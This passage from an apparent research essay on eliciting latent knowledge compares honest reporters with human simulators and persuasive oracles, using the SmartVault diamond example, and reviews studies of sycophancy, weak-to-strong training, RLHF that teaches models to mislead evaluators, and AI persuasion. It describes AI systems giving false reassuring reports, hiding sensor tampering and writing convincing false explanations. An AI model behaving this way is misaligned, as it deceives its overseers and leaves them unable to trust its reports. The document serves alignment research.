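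In the earlier example of the engineer who checks code, the agent's best-scoring answer about probably faulty code was "correct", because the engineer would probably pass it. Approval training can change that answer if the agent explains itself before the engineer decides. Suppose, using invented figures, that "incorrect" with a test that makes the bug appear convinces the engineer 95% of the time, while "correct" with a plausible but mistaken argument that a lock prevents the bug convinces the engineer 85% of the time. The approval rule then gives the honest answer, while the belief rule still gives "correct". If the argument about the lock instead convinces the engineer 97% of the time, the approval rule gives the false answer.

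Approval favours truth when the best honest case convinces the evaluator more often than the best false one. A persuasive oracle can then be more truthful than a human simulator, because it wins approval by showing people evidence they missed, while a human simulator only predicts what they would believe without it.

Honest arguments may do well because a true claim often has consequences that the evaluator can check, such as a test that fails or a shadow that points the wrong way, and a false story has to avoid contradicting any of them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that people may judge more accurately when asked to choose in light of an argument than when asked only which option they prefer. But it warns that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability, and that different ways of asking will interact with their biases differently. Everitt and colleagues are similarly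 cautious about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. They write that debate gives the user a powerful way to find flaws in an answer but doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

ELK is difficult because it concerns facts that evaluators cannot check. An honest reporter can sometimes make such a fact checkable by pointing to the right frame of the video. When no available evidence would distinguish a true explanation from a false one, evaluators have to judge them by how well they read. Their approval is then a poor guide to the truth in the cases for which developers wanted a reporter.

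### A thousand plans for the vault

In an invented example of how these rules affect the diamond, the SmartVault's planner considers 1,000 plans. Twenty keep the diamond safe, 30 leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, and 950 end in a theft that anyone watching the video would notice. For each plan, the evaluators ask the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject the plan if the answer is "no".

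With a direct translator, 20 plans remain, all of them good. With a human simulator, 50 remain, because a person watching the video would find the fakes as convincing as the real diamond. Thirty of the 50 are bad, so a planner that picked one at random would lose the diamond 60% of the time. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explain this with two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" only in the world with the diamond.

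Assuming a random choice may also be too optimistic, because the planner picks the plan whose forecast looks best. If protecting the diamond involves a struggle beside the pedestal, and leaving a fake produces a quiet night on camera, then leaving a fake looks best, and the 60% figure could become 100%.

Christiano and colleagues write that a human simulator would bring developers "back to incentivizing the SmartVault to tamper with sensors". The planner searches for plans that get a "yes", and the human simulator answers "yes" when a person who saw the video would believe that the diamond is there. In effect, the planner searches for videos that would make a person believe it. Together, the reporter and the planner select plans for their effect on what people believe. This requires no intention to mislead, since the reporter only predicts beliefs and the planner only searches for high scores.

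This helps to explain the shift in Alexander's essay. The security system learns to convince people by changing what the camera shows, and the reporter then gives a false "yes" because that is what people would believe from the picture. The vault as a whole can therefore be persuasive even if its reporter is a pure human simulator.

The arrangement also weakens one argument for the safety of oracles. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), question-answering systems have some safety advantages because they affect the world only through their answers, and developers can design them to have no long-term goals. In the vault, the answers go not only to people but also to a planner, which uses them to choose among plans too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to reflect on each one. A reporter with no goals can therefore still steer what the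 vault does.

Now suppose the developers replace the human simulator with a reporter that can explain its answers, and score it by evaluators' approval. In 100 of the 950 obvious thefts, it gives a false explanation that evaluators accept. The explanation is that the man with the bag is a jeweller who is taking the diamond away to clean it and will return it to the pedestal before the video ends. Evaluators now approve 150 plans, and 130 of them lose the diamond.

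Under the approval rule, the reporter would tell the jeweller story only if it scored higher than the truthful answer, "No, a man has taken it", which evaluators who can see the theft would readily approve. This might happen if evaluators slightly favoured good news, approving 99% of cheerful answers with a good story and 97% of plain reports of theft. It would happen much more often if developers scored the reporter on whether people accepted the plan, since a truthful "no" would then always lose the reward. The damage from persuasion therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators are approving the answer or the plan.

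The effect can also go the other way if honest evidence is more convincing. An approval-trained reporter might expose 25 of the 30 fakes by pointing out a scratch missing from the replica or a reflection in the wrong place. Evaluators would then approve only 25 plans, five of them bad.

| Reporter | Safe plans approved | Fakes approved | Obvious thefts approved | Share of approved plans that lose the diamond |
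|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Human simulator | 20 | 30 | 0 | 60% |
| Approval-trained, explains away 100 thefts | 20 | 30 | 100 | 87% |
| Approval-trained, exposes 25 fakes | 20 | 5 | 0 | 20% |

The human simulator makes errors only in cases that people would already get wrong. It reports all 950 obvious thefts, because a person watching would see them. Persuasion can cause errors in cases that people would have judged correctly, and it can also correct errors that the human simulator would have left alone. Developers could get a fair estimate of how often a human simulator will mislead them by counting how often people misjudge the videos. For an approval-trained reporter, they would have to know how people judge the videos after hearing its explanations.

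### What the impossibility theorems leave out

The theorems by Friedl and colleagues apply differently when an agent copies human beliefs than when it changes them. Theorem 5.1, which says that learnable mistakes make every robustly capable agent a dishonest evaluation simulator, covers only unmediated decisions (Definition 16). In an unmediated decision, the agent's answer can affect the score directly, but not by changing something else that affects the score.

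An evaluator fits this definition if they write down their verdict before reading the answer, but not if they read the answer first, because the answer then affects the verdict and therefore the score. This implies that Theorem 5.1 applies to human simulators and does not extend to persuasive oracles, though Friedl and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

The proof would fail at two points if the engineer read the agent's explanation before judging the code. First, it relies on the best-scoring answer being the engineer's most probable verdict, but that verdict would now depend on whether the agent answered "incorrect" with a test attached or "correct" with an argument about a lock. The best-scoring answer could then be honest, as in the invented figures. Second, the proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents' causal models, which also assumes an unmediated decision. Friedl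 and colleagues cite work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that partly extends the theorem to mediated decisions, which might repair the second step but not the first.

Theorem 5.2, which says that even perfect feedback in training may produce an evaluation simulator, does not depend on this assumption. Friedl and colleagues do not list the theorem among those that need an unmediated decision, and they remark in the proof of its supporting lemma that an agent with the wrong goal exists whether or not the condition holds. The theorem needs two goals that reward the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

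A similar argument seems to work for persuasion. If the most convincing answer in every training case is also the true one, an agent that seeks approval and an agent that reports its beliefs would get the same scores, and a training method that did not favor one over the other could produce either. Outside training, the approval-seeking agent might meet a question for which a false answer is more convincing than the true one. Friedl and colleagues do not prove this version. The possible bad outcome in their theorem is the evaluation simulator, and the formulas in their proof assume that the answer does not change the evaluator's verdict.

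### Goals, influence and cures

One objection to equating the two problems is that persuasion seems to need a goal, and a human simulator need not have one. It may have learned an efficient way to work out what a person would conclude, with no preference about what anyone believes, so it would give the same answer even if nobody were going to read it.

A persuasive oracle, like the one in the bridge example, may not have such a goal either, so this difference is real but smaller than it seems. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that a trained system's utility is "a kind of fiction", because its parameters stay fixed and it receives no more rewards once training ends. This fiction is useful because the system still acts as if it were maximising its old reward. One can describe a human simulator as trying to match labels, and a persuasive oracle as trying to win approval, in the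 same limited sense.

The objection has more force against the oracles that Armstrong and O'Rourke model. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement and at least one answer would get it released. ARC's argument for the human simulator doesn't require an AI that aims to escape, so someone who doubts that AI systems will have that aim could still accept the whole argument.

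It is harder to maintain that a human simulator has no influence. Its answer agrees with what a person would believe from the video, so it does not usually reverse anyone's opinion. But it can make people more confident than they should be. Take an owner who is 95% sure that the diamond is safe and who believes that the reporter is right 99% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there. The owner starts with odds of 19 to 1, and multiplies them by 99 on hearing "yes":

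19 × 99 = 1,881, or a probability of about 99.95%

If the reporter is a human simulator that would have said "yes" whether or not the diamond was there, its answer gives no information about the diamond, and the owner should have stayed at 95%. By moving to 99.95%, the owner has in effect counted the same video twice. An owner who would have sent a guard to check when 95% confident might not bother at 99.95%.

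A human simulator can also change the mind of a reader who has not thought carefully. The formula for the belief rule describes an idealised person who makes full use of the observations. An owner who only glanced at the screen might overlook a theft that such a person would catch, and the reporter's "no" would then be persuasive and correct. The reporter influences people most when the belief it predicts differs from the belief of the person asking.

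The best reason to treat the two problems separately is that they need different solutions. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to influence people. On most occasions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on people.

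This works for share prices because the automatic system can look up the price a week later. To score answers about the vault, it would need the diamond's actual location, which the camera can't establish. The developers might use human judgement instead. When nobody reads the oracle's answer, a person could watch the video and decide whether the diamond is there, and the system could compare that verdict with the answer. The oracle would then score best by predicting what a person would conclude from the video without reading its answer. This is the belief rule, so a method meant to prevent persuasion would have trained a human simulator.

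Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which in its most extreme form can answer only "yes" or "no", does no better here. It can't tell a story about a jeweller, but a human simulator can still give a false answer about a fake diamond in one word. Developers could instead try to correct people's mistaken beliefs by letting the reporter explain what they have missed. The evaluators might then learn about the fake, but their verdicts would depend on what the reporter tells them.

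## What experiments show about models trained on human judgement

An experiment that directly tests whether training on human judgement produces a human simulator would need a model that knows the right answer and an evaluator who believes a wrong one. It would also need to show whether the model's answer followed the evaluator's belief or changed it. Experiments on language models usually meet only some of these conditions, and a wrong answer may mean only that the model did not know the right one.

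Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. People read a response before they rate it, so RLHF is a form of approval training.

### Answers that follow the user's opinion

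Researchers call a model sycophantic when its answers shift towards what the user seems to believe. They usually test for this by asking the model a question alone, then asking it again with the user's opinion attached. Because the user has already stated a belief, the model can follow the belief rule by matching it, without persuading anyone.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 42,608 factual questions with short, checkable answers. When the user backed a wrong answer, the models abandoned 19.5% of the answers they had got right when the user gave no opinion, averaged over nine topics. Some of this is noise, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. When the user backed the right answer, the models still abandoned 4.5% of their right answers. This probably understates the noise, because a correct hint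 should make the models more likely to keep a right answer.

The models therefore kept about four in five of their right answers when the user contradicted them. They changed right answers much more often on questions they were likely to know less well. Seo and colleagues graded difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer a question. In geography, the 14 models abandoned 10.7% of their right answers on the easiest questions and 43.2% on the hardest. A model that names an obscure river correctly may be only slightly more confident in that name than in another, and the user's opinion can then change its answer without any concealment. Larger models kept more of their right answers, and most of the improvement came between one billion and ten billion parameters. They were no better at correcting their wrong answers when the user's opinion was also wrong.

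Some of the apparent failures are true answers. One of the questions on which models switched most often, 84.4% of the time, asks what sort of creature a water moccasin is. The opinions on such questions sometimes name a broader or narrower category than the answer key, such as "snake", "reptile" or "viper", all of which correctly describe a water moccasin.

The framing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy most, from an average of 57% to 28%. The next most harmful framing attributed the claim to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Because the first framing asks what "we" think, repeating the stated belief is arguably the correct reply. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have turned the task into continuing a scenario. They also measured only outputs and leave open whether a model that adopts the stated answer still has the right one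 internally.

Headline rates of sycophancy should be read with similar care. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions, but changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

### Imitation, approval or honest updating

A model that abandons an answer it knew and agrees with the user may not be following the belief rule. The approval rule would also favour agreement if users dislike contradiction. Or the model may have taken the user's claim as evidence and changed its own estimate, in which case its new answer would be wrong but honest.

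In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to separate these explanations by testing GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They selected multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. The claim changed many answers regardless of its source, but it had a much larger effect when the prompt attributed it to a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was presented as the user's own belief. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than the user's.

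Shapira and colleagues then varied the audience. In one condition, the prompt told the model that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, the prompt said that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts added that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Similarly, in a comparison by Seo and colleagues, accuracy differed by at most two points depending on whether the user added "I will be evaluating your response" or "I always trust AI expertise".

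This is evidence against the idea that the model predicts, in each conversation, which answer its current audience will reward. It does not show that approval training played no part, because a model rewarded in training for agreeing may keep agreeing when there is nobody to please. It also does not distinguish honest updating from the belief rule, because a reporter that predicted what a person would conclude from the prompt would also give a textbook more weight than a stranger. The evidence that the models knew better is that their first answer was correct, but a correct answer to a multiple-choice question can be a lucky guess.

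A model can also get a low sycophancy score because it rarely changes its answers, even when a reliable source suggests a change. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted the same suggestion from a user and from a reliable source. Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time from the user and 27% from the source, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% and 98% of the time. On half of these questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so the percentages include both harmful and useful changes. Instructions not to defer to users also made models accept good sources less often. In two smaller open-weight models, disabling 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy reduced useful corrections too.

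The audience seems to matter more in moral disputes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' independent verdicts on personal conflicts with their replies to the person who described the conflict. Llama 3.3 70B shifted from blaming that person to excusing them at a rate of 46.3%, GPT-5 at 40.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 27.7%. The opposite shift was rare, at 4.0% for Llama, 3.5% for GPT-5 and none for Claude. A model that shifts gives one judgement when assessing the case and another when addressing the person concerned, which is closer to concealment than anything in the factual tests. But these disputes have no established correct answers, and some of the difference may be tact. The shift fits both the belief rule and the approval rule, since a person who believes they did nothing wrong will usually also like to hear it.

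Human ratings are a plausible cause of this agreeableness. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people whose ratings Anthropic had collected for training tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes when a bias in preference data passes into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

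*SWAY* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic models made people more confident in what they already believed, without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. The vault's owner became overconfident in the same way.

### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong experiments are closer to ARC's problem than sycophancy tests are, because they put mistakes in the training labels rather than a mistaken belief in the prompt. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels alone. Since the stronger model is trained to imitate the labels, it would repeat all of the small model's mistakes if it simulated that model perfectly.

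*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a student model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. The student therefore did more than imitate its supervisor's labels.

Later theory relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relationship as

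student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's answers depart from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a residual that depends on the setting. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A perfect evaluation simulator has zero misfit, so with the same ε the upper bound is 0.32, which doesn't guarantee any improvement over the supervisor.

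The student therefore has to learn the task without learning the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one theory, in which the student improves because it cannot fit those mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* lists other explanations, including a penalty that discourages the student from fitting every label and ending training before the student absorbs the errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that which errors a student learns depends on the student, so the most accurate supervisor is not necessarily the best teacher.

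These results favour the view that training can lead to something like direct translation even when the labels contain errors. They are less reassuring about human labellers. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may learn human mistakes more easily than the mistakes of a small network. Theorem 5.1 concerns learnable mistakes of this kind. Weak-to-strong experiments also measure accuracy, not honesty. When the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor, the score doesn't show whether it copied the mistake or made it independently.

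### From easy questions to hard ones

ARC's starting proposal depends on a reporter that learns honesty from easy questions staying honest on hard ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests a similar idea by training models to admit when an answer they have just given is false, then checking whether they become more honest about hidden objectives. Rewarding confessions separately from answers is itself a remedy, but one comparison in the paper is relevant to choosing the training labels.

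The comparison used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. In one version, the model was trained to admit an error whenever its answer was actually false, which largely eliminated the spread of honesty to other questions. In the other, it was trained to admit an error when it believed its answer was false, and most of that spread returned.

Suppose a model sincerely gives the wrong year for a treaty. A label based on the historical record trains it to add that its answer was false, although it has no reason to think so. The label is accurate, but it rewards the model for saying something it does not believe. ARC worried about labellers who know less than the model, but here the labels do harm because they contain information the model lacks. Friedl and colleagues note that even an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest, though it cannot always be truthful.

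Training models to give some false answers had a similar effect. The training did not include admissions, but the accuracy of the models' later admissions fell from 99% to 72%. Guessing would score 50%.

These questions were hard for the model but had known answers. ELK concerns questions that the model can answer and the evaluator can't, so the experiment does not show whether honesty would carry over to a theft that no labeller could detect. It does suggest that the easy questions should be easy for both the model and the people labelling them.

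### Approval training and evaluators' mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied persuasion more directly by measuring how often people accepted models' wrong answers before and after approval training. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs.

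For the reading task, the reward came from a model of human judgement. One version was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the code and write their own tests.

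| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

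Training raised evaluators' approval but hardly improved correctness. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there is not due to a change in which questions it failed. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the earlier program failed a test that an evaluator had written.

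These results fit the approval rule, because the evaluators' verdicts depended on what the model wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed how much the experiment shows. They found that training on the reading task used stories cut to a small fraction of their length. About 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story, so a model trained on its scores could only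 learn to sound right. When they ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and his colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, but gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original. When they removed the story text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended on details of the setup besides the missing text.

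The rebuttal covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so it cannot show how often people would accept the corrected model's mistakes. The problem was milder in the programming task, where roughly a third of the prompts were cut short. Chandna and his colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

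According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and his co-authors replied that they limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. That reasonably describes the evaluator's position in ELK, but the model in ELK has the missing information. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the reward model usually had enough of the story during training, and in the corrected one both had all of it. Neither team ran the experiment closest to ELK, which would give the full story only to the model. Wen and colleagues show that approval training can make a model more convincing when it lacks the information to answer reliably, but they don't show that the model hid an answer it knew. They tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity, but did little better than chance.

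*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring knowledge by comparing a model's internal belief with what it asserts. RLHF made the model more likely to assert claims it had considered improbable. The paper also varied the information the assistant had about whether a favourable feature was present. Before RLHF, the model asserted the feature's presence in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the feature was absent. RLHF increased the false claims considerably more in the cases with no information. This looks more like growing indifference to the truth than systematic concealment of known facts, although RLHF also weakened the link between belief and assertion.

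### When persuasion is the aim

A persuasive oracle's influence would depend partly on how well AI can change people's minds when that is its task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

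In the first experiment, AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Coaching with the same AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

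The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

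This is strong evidence that current systems can change beliefs, but not that approval training leads them to do so with false answers. The models were following instructions to persuade people on policy questions that have no correct answer. Persuading did not require falsehood either, since some of the models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did. But listeners reacted in much the same way to accurate and inaccurate claims, which is worrying for ELK because approval training rewards models based on such reactions.

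Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would offer little protection during training, because the evaluator usually gives a verdict immediately after reading the answer.

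## Remedies that improve the labels and the rewards

In ARC's starting proposal, the labellers know no more than anyone else who watches the video, so a reporter can match every label by predicting what a viewer would conclude. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for training cases in which the labeller knows what happened and a viewer would not, because the direct translator would score better than the human simulator on those cases. The possible sources they consider for these labels are the person who staged the event, people with AI assistants, and people who have adopted a better model of the world. Each source rules out one bad reporter, but another bad reporter would still fit the data.

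### Labels from the person who operated the vault

One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the outcome. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and plans to exploit number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator is no cleverer than the observer but knows what the plan was meant to do.

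A reporter that simulates the observer does badly here. If the observer's three ideas were a random draw from the hundred, they would include the operator's choice only 3% of the time, and the reporter would miss the other 97% of these attacks. The direct translator would report any tampering the predictor had detected, so it would lose points only when the predictor also failed to detect the tampering.

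The bad reporter that survives checks all hundred vulnerabilities. It still reasons with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any one observer. Some inferences, such as recovering an encrypted message, would take it impossibly long, but it only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal picture from a hacked camera, it has presumably identified the vulnerability, and a reporter of similar ability can identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The direct translator therefore does no better than this reporter on any training case.

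The two reporters give different answers once the AI devises an attack that no person could have planned. In ARC's example, the attack uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The direct translator reports the tampering, while the other reporter finds no sign of it in human terms and says nothing is wrong.

A reporter trained on operators' labels might instead predict what the operator would say. Christiano and colleagues reply that a human operator could only have found the transistor attack by luck, so the reporter would predict the answer of someone as surprised as the observer. They admit that luck is not the most likely explanation, since the operator might be dead and a more intelligent AI might now be making the decisions. But training would have contained nothing so improbable, so they still think the reporter could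 plausibly generalise in this way.

Operator labels offer more protection against persuasion. Someone who has just carried the diamond out of the building will not believe that a jeweller is about to bring it back. This holds even if the operator reads the reporter's answer before scoring it, because the operator's knowledge comes from neither the video nor the reporter. Approval training with operators as evaluators would therefore penalise false explanations of any trick that people can stage. The protection may not last once the reporter is in use, because the owner who then asks the questions has not staged the events. A reporter that had learned only that false stories fail with operators might still tell them to the owner.

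### Labels from people with AI assistants

The transistor attack succeeds because people lack a piece of knowledge, which developers could try to supply. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could make this much faster if they were trustworthy.

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals for making AI assistants trustworthy. Roughly, developers train assistants only on tasks that people can keep splitting until a person can judge the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues say that these methods may not work, but they assume the best case, in which the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. Christiano had already studied the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought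 the most severe were those that remain even in this case.

With such help, a human operator could stage the transistor attack and label it correctly. A reporter limited to people's original concepts would then get the answer wrong, however carefully it reasoned.

ARC's counterexample depends on how much computation is available. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect science, which proceeds by steps that people understand, to reach the same facts as gradient descent with the same amount of computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more computation to train. ARC wants a method that takes only a little more computation than training the same AI without the safeguard, and within that limit science may not uncover everything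 the predictor has learned. The reporter that survives reasons as well as it can with the best concepts that people and their assistants could reach with that much computation. It fits all the labels but misses any attack that relies on something beyond those concepts.

This result is weaker than the one about operators. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. They also reject the remedy partly for its price, though the owner of a single very valuable diamond might pay ten times as much for labels that cover more kinds of attack.

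For persuasion, the assumption that the assistants are honest matters more than the cost. The person can choose the label before reading the reporter's answer, so the reporter cannot influence it, but the assistants may already have done so. If training rewarded the assistants for being convincing, the labels would record whatever the assistants had led people to believe, and a reporter that matched the labels would repeat it. Developers who examined only the reporter would find an ordinary human simulator. This risk is hard to dismiss because participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

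Splitting a task into small pieces should reduce the danger, because people are harder to mislead about claims they can check. It helps less when an answer has no short justification. A predictor may forecast well for reasons that nobody can put into a short argument. The assistants could then say that the predictor's model implies a theft but be unable to prove it to a person.

### Imitative generalisation and lost concepts

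If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science, people might use it to improve their own picture of the world. Imitative generalisation is a speculative proposal for doing this. Developers consider possible changes to the human's Bayes net and train a model to predict how a person, with AI assistants, would forecast the video after adopting each change. They then search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. One way to write the score of a change z is

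score(z) = log P(observations | a person who has adopted z) + log P(z)

where P(z) is the probability that people gave to the change beforehand. A person then operates the vault and labels the results using the improved model. If the search works, it finds the best model that the budget allows, including knowledge that science could not have reached for the same price. The labels would then expose the reporter that survived the previous remedy.

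The remedy fails if the best model lacks the concepts in the question. Developers want a change that adds facts about transistors and keeps "diamond" and "robber" as they were. The penalty for improbable changes favours this, but it matters less as data accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a modest change adds 40 to the first term and incurs a penalty of 7, while a wholesale replacement adds 200 and incurs a penalty of 50. The replacement scores higher, 150 to 33. With a quarter as much data, the gains would be about 10 and 50, and the modest change would score higher, 3 to 0.

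Someone who had adopted the replacement model could forecast the video very well and still have no idea how to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues note that it would be worse if the new model kept a node called "diamond" but changed its meaning without anyone noticing, because the person would then give wrong labels with confidence.

How likely this is depends on the internal structure of unfamiliar models. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a mismatch as neat as an AI representing the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. They think ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with such a mismatch, since people could trace how the new structures make up the old ones. An AI could also predict society from principles that never refer to what individuals believe or want. They worry most about messier mismatches, such as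 rules of thumb about how to think that are mixed with beliefs about the world. They also consider it plausible that AI systems mostly use familiar concepts, and they could not say whether ontology mismatch made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%.

Christiano and colleagues see some hope of overcoming the mismatch. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, along with a program that turns it into video of ourselves walking about. Discovering the rules in that code unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts correspond to people and tables might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it. Developers could then use people's recognition of the right correspondence to train the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues cannot yet describe a test that would let people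 tell a correct correspondence from a wrong one in any model they might receive. Without one, developers are back to labelling examples and hoping that training does not find a human simulator.

The feeling that something has clicked into place is also a human judgment, so searching for correspondences that produce it would select for convincing ones. Imitative generalisation avoids this problem. It aims to change what people believe, but it scores each change by how well it forecasts observations, not by how much people like it afterwards. This protects people only from false accounts that make worse forecasts. If the screen in front of the camera shows a frozen picture, the false account that the diamond is still there will wrongly forecast changing daylight. But if the screen also reproduces the daylight, the true and false accounts forecast the same video, and the score depends on which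 one people already found more probable.

### Penalising only clearly worse answers

Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, and an appendix to the ARC report suggests ways to reduce or tolerate them. One is to stop requiring the reporter to reproduce human answers word for word, because that requirement rewards it for predicting how people phrase things.

Christiano and colleagues propose comparing each answer A with an alternative answer A′:

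loss(A) = 1 if the evaluator judges A unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise

Differences in wording and small disagreements about emphasis no longer lower the honest reporter's score. It loses points only when an evaluator is confident that it is wrong, so it can match the human simulator's score without learning how people talk.

A reporter that answers in probabilities would rarely be penalized. If it gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and the diamond does stay, the reporter was not clearly wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. ARC's more detailed design deals with this by having the predictor sample one specific course of events at a time. The reporter answers questions about that sample, so it can answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving a percentage. Developers who want a probability can draw many samples and count the answers. If the reporter's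 answer is that the diamond is gone in 98 samples out of 100, the estimated probability that it is gone is 98%.

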